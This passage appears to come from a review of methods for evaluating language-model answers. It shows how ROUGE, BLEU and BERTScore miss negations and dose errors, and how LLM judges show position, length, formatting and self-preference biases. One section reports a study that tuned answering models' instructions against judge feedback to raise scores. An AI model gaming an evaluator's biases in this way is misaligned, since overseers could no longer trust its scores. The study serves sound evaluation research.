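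All six words of Answer A appear in the eight-word reference, so its precision is 1, its recall is 6/8 and its F1 is 0.86. Answer B shares only the word "aspirin" with the reference, so its precision, recall and F1 are all 1/8, or 0.125. Answer A is dangerous and Answer B is correct, but Answer A's ROUGE-1 score is nearly seven times as high because the missing "do" and "not" count the same as any other two missing words.

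ROUGE-2 applies the same formulas to pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L replaces the count of matching words with the length of the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Both take word order into account. "Give paracetamol, not aspirin" and "Give aspirin, not paracetamol" contain the same four words, so ROUGE-1 is 1. ROUGE-2 is 0 because they share no adjacent pair, and ROUGE-L is 0.5. Neither ROUGE-2 nor ROUGE-L helps in the influenza example, because Answer A keeps the reference's word order.

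BLEU is older. Papineni and colleagues introduced it in 2002 for machine translation. It measures precision for single words and for runs of two, three and four words, takes the geometric mean, and lowers the result if the answer is shorter than the reference:

BLEU = b × (p₁ p₂ p₃ p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ to p₄ are the four precisions. The brevity penalty b is 1 if the answer is at least as long as the reference, and otherwise e^(1 − r/c), where r and c are the numbers of words in the reference and the answer. Every run of up to four words in Answer A also occurs in the reference, so only the penalty lowers its score. Answer B shares no pair of adjacent words with the reference, so p₂ and therefore the whole product are zero.

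| F1 or score | Answer A (dangerous) | Answer B (correct) |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.86 | 0.125 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.83 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.86 | 0.125 |
| BLEU | 0.72 | 0 |

BLEU scores of zero like this one are common for single answers. Papineni and colleagues meant BLEU to score a whole test set, pooling the counts from many sentences. Researchers who apply it to one answer usually add a small correction. Some papers multiply BLEU by 100.

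Numbers cause the same problem as negation. The 21-word reference answer on anaphylaxis in the first section begins "Give adrenaline 0.5 mg". An answer that copies it but changes the dose to 5 mg, a tenfold overdose, matches 20 of the 21 words and gets a ROUGE-1 score of 0.95. Some ROUGE software splits "0.5" into "0" and "5", so every word in the wrong answer has a match and the score rises to 0.98.

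### Comparing word vectors

BERTScore, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2019, replaces exact matches with degrees of similarity. They tested it mainly on translations and image captions. A language model such as BERT turns each word, or piece of a word, into a vector that depends on the sentence around it. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. If the reference has m words with vectors x and the answer has n words with vectors y, then

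R = (1/m) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/n) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Recall is the average similarity between each reference word and the answer word most similar to it. Precision is the same average with the reference and answer swapped, and F1 combines the two as before.

This should raise the score of Answer B. "Flu" is close to "influenza" and "paediatric" is close to "children", so words that ROUGE counted as mismatches now count as near matches. But each of Answer A's six words still has a near-perfect match in the reference, so its precision stays close to 1. The missing "not" lowers one of the eight terms in the recall average, and in a 100-word reference it would lower one of 100.

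The vectors carry some information about negation, because "give" has a somewhat different vector after "do not" than it does alone. But the formula cannot treat that difference as more important than a change of style.

Wrong doses and wrong names may be as hard to catch as the wrong route of injection in the anaphylaxis example. "5 mg" and "50 mg" occur in similar sentences, and so do the names of two antibiotics that doctors prescribe for different infections. A metric that recognises synonyms may therefore also treat the two antibiotics as nearly equivalent. How often this happens depends on the model that supplies the vectors. Researchers can test this by adding such errors to correct answers and checking how far the score falls.

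### Recognising a relevant answer is easier than recognising a good one

BERTScore values are also hard to interpret, because even unrelated texts score high. Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *RECOM*, using 11,528 questions from AskReddit, a forum where people ask for opinions and anecdotes. They had five small open models answer each question and compared each answer with the replies people had posted to that question, typically 14. As a baseline, they compared the replies with a model's answer to a different question.

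Average BERTScore F1 was between 0.853 and 0.866 for the real answers and 0.843 for the mismatched ones. Most of that score reflects the similarity between any two English texts, so 0.86 does not mean "86% right". The usual correction rescales the score as (F1 − b) / (1 − b), where b is the average for unrelated texts. After rescaling, the real answers averaged 0.20 to 0.27 and the mismatched ones 0.14.

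Krishnappa and colleagues then tested whether each metric distinguishes real answers from mismatched ones and whether it distinguishes one model from another. They expressed both results as Cohen's d, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation.

| | Real against mismatched answers | Largest gap between two models | Same gap after removing the effect of length |
|---|---|---|---|
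| Cosine similarity of whole texts | about 2 | below 0.1 | – |
| BERTScore precision | about 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.09 |

Cosine similarity in the first row uses a single vector for each text instead of one for each word. It was excellent at matching answers to their questions, but gave all five models almost the same score. BERTScore precision ranked the models almost exactly by answer length, from the shortest (12 words on average) to the longest (33). Short answers have an advantage in precision because a reply is more likely to contain a match for all of their words. Once the researchers removed the effect of length, hardly any difference between the models remained.

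The study had no human ratings, so the five models may have been about equally good. Three LLM judges also found little difference between them. The cosine result is therefore weak evidence that the metric misses real differences in quality. The BERTScore result is more worrying because, without the check on length, it would have looked like a ranking by quality.

Testing against mismatched answers is also a weak check for specialist questions. The harmful advice "Give aspirin to children with influenza" would pass easily because it is about the right drug, patients and illness.

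### Agreement with experts on single answers

*Beyond BLEU* (Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues, 2025) compared BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and exact matching with expert ratings of answers about botany. Experts rated accuracy, completeness, relevance, fluency and use of terminology. The metrics misrepresented quality particularly when answers paraphrased the reference, left something out or used specialist language. Some high-scoring answers contained critical factual errors or omissions. If an answer leaves out a ten-word warning from a 200-word reference, its ROUGE-1 recall falls by only 0.05.

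Collecting several reference answers may help automated scores recognize correct answers that are worded differently. *MORQA* (Yim, Ben Abacha and colleagues, 2025) did this for medical questions in English and Chinese, most of which had at least two answers written by medical professionals. The English questions on skin conditions and wounds came with photographs. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen-VL-Chat answered them, and two practising doctors rated the answers to each test set as 0, 0.5 or 1. The general health questions, along with their answers and ratings, came from a 2017 competition. The table gives Kendall's tau between each automated score and the human rating of overall quality.

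| | Skin | Wounds | General health |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| BLEU (a variant for several references) | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| BERTScore, best-matching reference | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

ROUGE-1 was almost useless on questions about skin and wounds, even with several reference answers. BERTScore did much better and equalled GPT-4o on general health, though that set had only 40 questions. On wounds, BERTScore was half as good as GPT-4o.

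Despite the tie on general health, BERTScore matched the human verdict only 29% of the time, compared with 65% for GPT-4o, when Yim and colleagues used the scores to call a win, loss or tie between two answers. They counted two answers as tied if their BERTScores differed by less than 0.05, which probably produced far too many ties because BERTScore values lie so close together.

Adding references can raise the scores of good paraphrases, but it usually doesn't lower the scores of bad answers. Suppose a second expert had written "Avoid aspirin in children and teenagers with flu." Answer B would then share three words with a reference, and its ROUGE-1 would rise from 0.125 to 0.38. But evaluators usually keep the score from the best-matching reference, so the dangerous Answer A would still get 0.86 from the first reference, however many others were added.

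The Chinese results were more favourable to the formulas. On a set of online consultations, BERTScore had a tau of 0.31 with the ratings, slightly above GPT-4o's 0.28. On skin questions, ROUGE-2 had a tau of 0.33, against 0.36 for GPT-4o. Yim and colleagues suggest that the shorter sentences helped. Another likely reason is that the Chinese rater scored whether each answer was factually consistent with the references, while the English-language doctors could disagree with the references. Reference-based formulas are better suited to the Chinese rater's task. Neither explanation accounts for the wound questions, where BERTScore's tau in Chinese was only 0.10 and GPT-4o's was 0.38.

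Yim and colleagues also scored the doctors' answers as if a system had written them, comparing one doctor's answer to each wound question with the answers of two others. In English, the doctors' average ROUGE-L was 0.44 and GPT-4o's was 0.45, and BERTScore was 0.66 for both. Human raters scored the doctors well above GPT-4o, at 0.975 against 0.863. In Chinese, the doctors' ROUGE-L was 0.23 and GPT-4o's was 0.50, though human raters gave the doctors 0.975 and GPT-4o 0.66.

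The comparison was slightly unfair to the doctors, because GPT-4o's answers were scored against three references and theirs against two. It still shows that an excellent answer can have a ROUGE-L of 0.44. Most of what these doctors wrote would have failed a target such as "ROUGE-L above 0.6".

Overlap works much better when an answer is little more than a name or a date. For *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) asked models for lists of facts, such as the awards a film was nominated for. A program paired each item in a model's list with the most similar item in the reference list. Human graders then marked 3,313 items as correct or incorrect.

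Marking an item correct when its ROUGE-1 score was at least 0.5 matched the graders' decisions on 89.3% of items, with a kappa of 0.74. An LLM judge matched them on 92.8%, with a kappa of 0.79. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran explain that people rarely paraphrase names, dates and titles, so judging meaning adds little to counting shared words.

The small gap still matters for some kinds of item. "NE Patriots" is correct when the reference is "New England Patriots", but it fails with a ROUGE-1 score of 0.4. "Treaty of Paris 1763" is wrong when the reference is "Treaty of Paris 1783", but it passes with a score of 0.75. The questions were about general knowledge. The same method could check a list of drugs if every answer used generic names, but a correct answer that used a brand name would score zero.

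*CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025) contains factual questions about local geography, culture and history in Czechia, Slovakia and Ukraine. Most of the reference answers were short noun phrases. Native speakers judged whether each model's answer was correct. For text questions, ROUGE-L had an average correlation of 0.48 with those judgments, compared with 0.79 for an LLM judge.

The average hides a large difference between languages. ROUGE-L's correlation was 0.66 for Czech questions but only 0.15 for Ukrainian ones, while chrF, a metric that counts shared runs of characters, reached 0.63 in Ukrainian. The likely cause is the ROUGE software, since some ROUGE programs discard every character outside the Latin alphabet, which would leave almost nothing of a Ukrainian answer to compare.

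### Rankings of whole systems

The formulas are better at comparing systems' average quality than at scoring single answers. In CUS-QA, ROUGE-L's correlation with human judgments rose from 0.48 for single answers to 0.92 for systems' average scores. For these averages, BLEU reached 0.88 and BERTScore 0.86. These are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Correlations between the formulas' rankings of the systems and the human rankings were lower, at 0.83 for ROUGE-L and 0.73 for BLEU.

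However, each comparison had only five models, and a random ranking of five reaches a rank correlation of 0.8 about once in 15 tries. The figures are averages over six combinations of country and language, which makes luck less likely, but the same five models appear in all six. The models also differed a great deal in accuracy, with the best answering 59% of the Czech questions correctly and the worst 23%. The results were less consistent on questions about photographs, where ROUGE-L still reached 0.84 but BERTScore fell to −0.11.

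*Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2025) provides stronger evidence because it compares 28 systems on a specialist task. Each system used an excerpt from a medical record to answer 100 questions that patients or their families had asked about a hospital stay. One person asked whether their 88-year-old mother had needed the antibiotics she received after a head injury, and the record showed that she had been developing pneumonia. Three medical students rated each of the 2,800 answers on whether it answered the question, used the record properly and drew on general medical knowledge.

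When a clinician had written the reference answers, the ranking by BERTScore had a tau of 0.56 with the students' ranking on whether the systems answered the question, and the ranking by ROUGE-1 had a tau of 0.44. Soni and Demner-Fushman describe the automated rankings as closely matching the human ones, which somewhat overstates the agreement. Without ties, a tau of 0.56 means that BERTScore put about 295 of the 378 pairs of systems in the same order as the students did and 83 in the opposite order.

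A ranking based on only one student's rating of each answer had a tau of 0.96 with the ranking based on all three ratings. That figure is somewhat inflated because the one rating was also among the three. Even so, one rating per answer would have ranked these systems much better than BERTScore did. But BERTScore needed only 100 reference answers instead of 2,800 ratings, and adding a 29th system would take almost no extra work.

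The choice of reference mattered more than the choice of formula. Soni and Demner-Fushman also tried replacing the clinician's answer with the patient's question joined to the essential sentences of the record. BLEU's tau for answering the question was then −0.39, and BERTScore's also became negative, so systems that scored well against this reference tended to be worse at answering. This is probably because many poor answers repeated or rephrased the record, and so shared many words with it, without addressing the patient's question.

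The same substitute was a good reference for judging whether an answer used the record properly. BLEU had a positive tau of 0.31 to 0.44, depending on how the researchers combined the students' ratings. A high score against a source document is thus evidence that an answer draws on the document, but it may also be evidence that the answer is less useful.

Better systems and longer answers make ranking harder. In *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), experts graded six leading models on business decisions in Europe. Experts had also written reference answers for 32 of the questions. The expert scores below are averages on a 1-to-5 scale, ROUGE is a version of ROUGE-L for longer texts, and BLEU is on its 100-point scale.

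| Model | BLEU | ROUGE | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.7 | 0.43 | 4.15 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.5 | 0.41 | 3.78 |
| Opus 4.8 | 4.1 | 0.43 | 3.68 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5 | 0.41 | 3.57 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.41 | 3.30 |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | 0.36 | 3.10 |

Mistral Large ranked last on both ROUGE and BLEU, as it did with the experts. The other five models' ROUGE scores are within 0.02 of one another, although the experts' scores for them span 0.85 points. Opus 4.8 had the highest BLEU score but ranked third with the experts.

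Arnal and colleagues conclude that such metrics are not useful for measuring leading models on this kind of task, though the rankings are less bad than that suggests. To two decimal places, ROUGE puts ten of the 15 pairs in the experts' order, reverses one and ties four. But a user comparing GPT-5.5 with GLM-5.2 would see no difference, and with 32 questions a gap of 0.02 could easily be chance.

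On single answers, ROUGE had a correlation of 0.37 with the experts' average score, and BLEU had a correlation of 0.27. These correlations are low partly because the expert scores are noisy. Two experts' rubric scores on the full set of questions had a correlation of only 0.29 with each other. This noise is a poor explanation for the near-tie between five models, because averaging over many questions removes much of it.

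### What the favourable cases have in common

Overlap and embedding metrics did best on short answers. The items in ListQA were names and dates, the CUS-QA references were mostly a few words long, and the hospital systems had to answer in under 75 words. A short answer leaves less room for paraphrase, and each wrong word affects the score more. Long business advice can take many acceptable forms, and much of the overlap between two such texts is ordinary vocabulary.

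The favourable cases also had references that answered the question directly. An expert has to write or at least check these references, and they need to be phrased as a good system would phrase them. If the reference uses "influenza" and "do not give" while every good system writes "flu" and "avoid", the metric will penalise all the good systems and may favour a bad one that copies the textbook phrase.

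Large differences between systems also helped. CUS-QA compared models whose rates of correct answers differed by up to 36 percentage points, and in EuroExec the formulas clearly separated only the weakest model from the others. A developer can therefore use ROUGE to notice that an update has badly damaged a system, but it is much less suitable for choosing between two good products.

All the successful rankings were based on scores averaged over many questions, about 100 in the hospital study and several hundred for each country's text questions in CUS-QA. Averaging does not remove a bias towards short answers or text copied from the record, because such a bias favours the same systems on every question.

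Researchers can check for these conditions before relying on a metric. They can score mismatched answers to establish a floor, as RECOM does, and score one expert's answers against another's to see what scores good answers receive, as MORQA does. If the systems score as high as the experts, as GPT-4o did on the wound questions, a higher score is no longer evidence of a better answer.

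## How a language-model judge reaches a verdict

Unlike a formula, a language model can identify a changed route of injection as dangerous, if it has the medical knowledge and applies it. But its verdict also depends on the wording of the prompt, the order of the answers, how a program turns the output into a number, and chance.

### From prompt to score

Answer A in the anaphylaxis example included advice to inject adrenaline into a vein. To score it, a researcher sends the model a prompt containing the question, the answer and a criterion, such as "Rate medical accuracy from 1 to 5, where 1 means that the advice could cause serious harm." The prompt may also include a reference answer, and it usually specifies the output format, such as a short explanation followed by a score. The model writes any reasoning the prompt requires, then the score. A program extracts the score from the text,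 and the researcher averages the scores over answers, criteria or repeated runs.

Adding a reference answer to the prompt can change a judge's verdict. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare answers to ten maths questions, showing it each pair in both orders. GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 cases. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced this to 6. Having it solve the problem separately, and adding that solution to the prompt as a reference, reduced it to 3. GPT-4 could solve some of these problems by itself, but the wrong answers in the prompt misled it. In medicine or law the model's own solution may also be wrong, so a reference answer from an expert is safer.

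The score itself contains less information than the model produces. Before it writes a score, the model assigns a probability to each possible one, and most programs keep only the score that comes out. Suppose a judge gives two answers these probabilities:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 4.1 |
| Second answer | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 3.2 |

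The judge's most likely score is 5 for both answers, so using that score produces a tie. The mean, which weights each score by its probability, is lower for the second answer because the judge gave it a 30% chance of deserving a 1. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared the two methods against human preferences and found the mean more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. Ties explain much of the gap. On a nine-point scale, GPT-4o's most likely scores were equal for 17% of pairs, and on those pairs the mean still favored the better answer about 72% of the time. Calculating the mean requires the model's probabilities, which some providers do not offer.

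When a rubric has several criteria, someone also has to decide how to combine the scores. The prompt in *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) asked for five criterion scores and a separate overall verdict, so the verdict did not have to follow from the scores. The alternative is to add up the scores outside the model with fixed weights. With equal weights, an answer that scores 5 for relevance, clarity and completeness but 1 for accuracy averages 4, which would be far too high for Answer A. *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, a study of drilling reports, compared a single score, weighted criteria and outside aggregation. It reports that prompt and aggregation choices caused large shifts in reliability even for the larger judges, and that smaller judges failed to keep track of numbers and terminology.

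### Scores, choices and fault checks

Pointwise judging requires a stable idea of what separates a 3 from a 4. Zheng and colleagues warned that such scores may shift when the judge model changes and may miss small differences between answers. Pairwise judging requires only a comparison, and pass-or-fail judging requires a definition of the fault and a threshold for reporting it.

A model can rank the same answers differently when it scores them than when it compares them in pairs. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models as judges of six answers to each of 650 general questions. When the answers came from models of very different ability, the ordering implied by GPT-5 Chat's scores matched its pairwise choices for 78% of pairs. When a single model had written all six answers, the match fell to 42%. Both figures were the highest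 of any judge tested.

Pairwise judges also tend to name a winner when there isn't one. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 declared a tie for only 4.25% of single-turn queries, including cases where both answers were poor. It reversed the human preference 1,102 times, compared with 817 for a method that checked answers against a list of facts. A hospital could avoid some of these errors by running a pass-or-fail check first and comparing only the answers that pass.

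A jury combines the verdicts of several models. If three judges are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right about 90% of the time when their mistakes are independent, but only 80% of the time when they all make the same mistakes. Language models learn from similar text, so they are likely to share some mistakes and benefit less from voting than independent judges would. Feng and colleagues measured how often a verdict changed when the two answers swapped places. A jury of three strong models changed its verdict 7% less often than its best member when the answers differed clearly, and 2% less often when they were similar. Having copies of one model debate the verdict usually made it less consistent.

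### The MT-Bench result

Much of the reputation of LLM judges comes from one finding by Zheng and colleagues that GPT-4 agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time. Their test, MT-Bench, has 80 two-part questions in eight categories, including writing, role play, maths and coding. Six models answered the questions, then GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and chose the better one or declared a tie. The people cast about 3,000 votes. The table shows the results for the first part of each question.

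| | GPT-4 and a human | Two humans | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ties left out | 85% | 81% | 50% |
| Ties included | 66% | 63% | 33% |

The well-known figure comes from the first row, which excludes the 36% of votes where either rater declared a tie or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers changed. Corrected for the chance rates in the table, GPT-4's agreement with a human is 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them. In both rows, GPT-4 still did about as well as a second human rater, which was remarkable in 2023.

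Agreement with the MT-Bench raters does not show that a judge can replace a doctor or lawyer. The raters said which answer they preferred, and Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this single choice combined accuracy, relevance and creativity. A graduate student can pick the better travel blog about Hawaii but may not notice a wrong drug dose. If the judge also misses the error, the two agree, which raises the agreement rate.

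The models in the test also varied widely in ability, from the early LLaMA-13B to GPT-4. GPT-4 agreed with humans nearly 100% of the time on the most unequal pairs but about 70% of the time on the closest ones, where a buyer most needs help.

When raters disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. The raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. A fluent explanation may have corrected some careless votes, but it could also persuade a non-specialist to accept a medical error. Evaluating a judge in a specialist field therefore requires comparing its verdicts with those of specialists in that field.

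### The order of the answers

An easy test for position bias is to run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. Zheng and colleagues ran this test on pairs of similar answers from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of pairs, and it favoured the first answer in most of the others. Claude v1 was consistent for only 24%.

The order of two answers still affects a judge's verdict when the answers differ. Feng and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave inconsistent verdicts after the answers were swapped on 7% of pairs when the answers varied widely in quality and on 25% when they were similar. For GPT-5 Chat the figures were 14% and 44%. Some of these changes may be random, since a judge can also change its verdict when the order stays the same. Soumik reports that position bias has become negligible, because five models from 2024 and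 2025 favored one position over the other by at most 4 percentage points when given two identical answers. But this is an easy test, since even the judges of 2023 declared identical answers a tie.

Randomising the order of the answers removes position bias from a system's average score but leaves individual verdicts unreliable. A more cautious method is to judge both orders and call a tie if the verdicts conflict. In Soumik's tests, this rule raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human votes on MT-Bench from 63.5% to 68.2%. It lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 73% to 62% on LLMBar, a set of pairs in which one answer is clearly better and the other only looks appealing. Soumik concludes that swapping the order discards correct verdicts, and advises against it for high-stakes evaluation.

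Much of that loss comes from the way he counted ties. If a verdict flips when the answers are swapped, it is right in one order and wrong in the other, so a single run gets about half of such pairs right by luck. But a tie on LLMBar always counts as an error. Giving half a point for a tie, as Wang and colleagues do, would remove most of the difference. In a high-stakes evaluation, flipped verdicts are useful because they show which pairs an expert should read.

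### Length, formatting and authorship

To test whether a model rates longer answers higher, researchers pad an answer without adding information. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists and inserted a reworded copy of each list. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each rated the padded version higher in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two.

Soumik compared original answers with expanded versions about 2.8 times as long, and plain text with the same content in Markdown, which adds headings, bullet points and bold type. Each number below is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer or formatted version, minus the share in which it preferred the other.

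| Judge | Longer version | Formatted version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

These judges could still recognise when extra length was useful. When Soumik cut complete answers to about 40% of their length, the judges chose the full version in at least 88% of cases. The formatting effect is larger and harder to justify. On a sample of 30 pairs, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

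Stripping the formatting before judging is a simple way to remove a judge's preference for it. The preference for longer answers is harder to remove, and none of Soumik's remedies reduced it across all the models. A judge's agreement with experts cannot rule out this preference, because the attorneys in *JudgmentBench* and probably the physicians in *CQA-EVAL* also favoured longer answers. Testing the judge on padded answers can detect the preference even when the experts share it.

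Self-preference is harder to demonstrate, because a judge may prefer its own text when that text is in fact better, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude v1 gave its own a rate 25% higher, but GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. They had too little data to say whether this was a real bias. Comparing the judge with humans on the same answers, as Han and Kim did with Chatbot Arena votes, helps to separate bias from a real difference in quality. The usual advice, repeated in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), is to take the judge from a different model family, but this does not help if judges from every family favour the same features of machine-written text.

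### Prompt wording and repeated runs

Changing the prompt can affect a judge's agreement with human votes as much as changing the model. With a minimal prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with human votes on 58.0% of Soumik's MT-Bench pairs. Asking for step-by-step analysis raised this to 65.2%, and adding a rubric and swapping the answers raised it to 69.5%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement stayed between 65.5% and 66.7% with every prompt. A published agreement figure therefore applies to a particular combination of model and prompt, and anyone who changes the prompt needs to measure agreement again.

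Feng and colleagues suggest that a judge's criteria shift with the answers it is given. They had models write one rubric for each question and use it for every pair of answers to that question, which reduced inconsistent verdicts by 16%.

A judge can also give different verdicts on the same prompt, because a language model normally picks each word at random from its probabilities. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight judges (models that anyone can download) three times each with the same prompt and settings. In one task the judges decided whether a summary was consistent with its source article, and in another they compared MT-Bench conversations. The table shows the agreement between runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

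| Judge | Summaries | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller, distilled version) | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Qwen3, the most consistent of the judges, gave the same MT-Bench verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of cases. A single run would not have shown which verdicts would stay the same if repeated.

On the summaries, taking the majority verdict of three runs raised balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on consistent and inconsistent summaries) from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama, from 69.8% to 72.3% for DeepSeek and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen. Another remedy is to switch off the random choice of words so that the model always gives the same output. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that this lowers accuracy, but the losses were only 0.2 to 0.7 percentage points, no more than the usual variation between runs. A stronger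 objection is that it hides uncertainty, because a judge that would have been wrong in two runs out of three will probably be wrong every time and look perfectly consistent.

Averages vary much less from run to run than single verdicts do. When Feng and colleagues repeated their whole evaluation ten times with two Qwen models, the overall rate of inconsistent verdicts hardly changed, because each repetition averaged over thousands of comparisons. Repeated runs matter most when a single verdict decides something, such as whether a patient sees an answer.

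### Tuning answers to a judge

All these biases become more serious once developers use a judge's scores to improve a system. *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (Elganayni, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied this with open questions from Swiss law exams. Two models scored the answers from 0 to 100. The strict judge, DeepSeek-V3, gave the same models' answers lower scores than the lenient judge, Qwen3 32B, did.

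The researchers kept the judges' prompt fixed and changed the instructions given to the models that answered the questions. A program collected answers that scored worse than those produced with the original instructions, and the answering model used the judge's feedback to write a critique and revise the instructions. After each of six rounds, the program kept the version that scored best on 240 other questions. The final test used 2,541 new questions. The table shows the gain in points over the original instructions.

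| Answering model | Tuned to strict, scored by strict | Tuned to lenient, scored by strict | Tuned to lenient, scored by lenient | Tuned to strict, scored by lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 3.40 | 7.17 | 5.45 | 2.31 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.79 | 3.50 | 4.20 | 1.00 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.72 | 3.92 | 6.51 | 3.21 |
| Qwen3 235B | 5.97 | 12.06 | 6.74 | 5.77 |

For three of the four models, tuning to the lenient judge raised the strict judge's scores more than tuning to the strict judge did. Elganayni and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each judge gave. The strict judge penalised content that did not belong in the answer, which produced narrow instructions, including one version with a warning about particular articles of the Swiss criminal code. The lenient judge mostly pointed out omissions, which produced general advice on how to structure a legal analysis. The explanation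 is plausible, but it rests on one pair of judges and one tuning run for each combination.

It is less clear whether the answers became legally sounder. The researchers read the ten with the largest score gains and found them more detailed and legally plausible, but these were the cases most likely to look good, and no independent lawyers graded them blind. All ten were also longer than before. The gains carried over from one judge to the other, so they did not depend only on the judge used for tuning, but both judges may give higher scores for length and tidy structure.

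Tuning can also change a ranking. Under the strict judge, Qwen3 235B scored 56.6 and gpt-oss-120b scored 62.9 with the original instructions. After tuning to the lenient judge, Qwen3 235B scored 68.7 and would have ranked above an untuned gpt-oss-120b. A fair comparison requires tuning every system or none, then having lawyers grade a sample of answers from before and after tuning.

### Six judges on German clinical texts

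The most thorough test of these weaknesses in a specialist field is *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* (Pakull, Warmer and colleagues, 2026), which studied summaries and letters from a German university hospital. As with medical answers, the judges had to assess specialist writing against clinicians' ratings, but the texts were not replies to questions.

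The six judges were open-weight models with 24 to 235 billion parameters, which a European hospital can run without sending patient data elsewhere. Pakull and colleagues tested each with a basic prompt, with the detailed rules used to train the human raters, and with worked examples. They also combined three of the models into a jury. For each format, they then took a judge that matched the clinicians well and examined how many conclusions would change if it replaced the clinicians.

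| Format | Texts | Effect of replacing the clinicians | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | Summaries of medical reports and nursing records | 57.2% of ratings changed category | 48.5 to 64.8 |
| Pairwise | 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one by a person and one by a model | 41.7% of winners changed | 26.9 to 58.4 |
| Pass-or-fail | 710 sections of letters to cancer patients | 10.2% of serious errors missed | 5 to 18 |

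Many of the pointwise changes were by a single point on a five-point scale, but they mostly went in the same direction. The judge, gpt-oss-120b, rated the accuracy of report summaries 0.66 points too high on average and their succinctness 1.31 points too high. It rated the thoroughness of nursing summaries 1.05 points too low. AC2 penalizes such errors only slightly, because with the weights used here a one-point difference still receives 15/16 of full credit. Judges reached an AC2 of up to 0.87 on the report summaries, although each had a larger average error than the human raters.

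Pairwise judging had the worst results. Swapping the order of the two discharge summaries reversed between 17% and 34% of verdicts, depending on the judge, and the reversals favoured the machine-written summary much more often than the human one. The most extreme case was MedGemma 27B, a model with extra medical training, where 32% of verdicts reversed in favour of the machine-written summary and 2% in favour of the human one. Clinicians preferred the human-written summary in 84.6% of verdicts and declared a tie in 8.0%. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the human-written summary was preferred in 66.3% of verdicts and there were no ties.

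Other judges shifted towards the machine-written summaries more often than Qwen3 235B, the judge that had written them, so self-preference alone probably does not explain the shift. Pakull and colleagues conclude that the judges share a bias towards surface features of machine-written text. If so, choosing a judge from another model family would not have solved the problem.

Two oncologists had marked the errors in the letters, and a section counted as faulty if either of them found a major or critical one. The judges' recall of faulty sections ranged from 0.13 to 0.90. Qwen3 235B with the detailed rules had the highest recall but also the lowest AC1, 0.517, because it wrongly flagged so many sound sections. Most sections were sound, so AC1 favours a judge that passes nearly everything.

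Suppose 90 of the 710 sections were faulty. A judge that caught 81 of them and wrongly flagged 200 good sections would come close to Qwen3's two figures. A judge that caught only 12 and flagged no good sections would score much higher on AC1.

| | Faulty sections caught | False alarms | Recall | AC1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilant judge | 81 of 90 | 200 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| Permissive judge | 12 of 90 | 0 | 0.13 | 0.87 | 0.21 |

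The vigilant judge would be far more useful to the hospital as a first screen. Staff would have to read 281 sections instead of 710, though the judge would still miss nine faulty ones.

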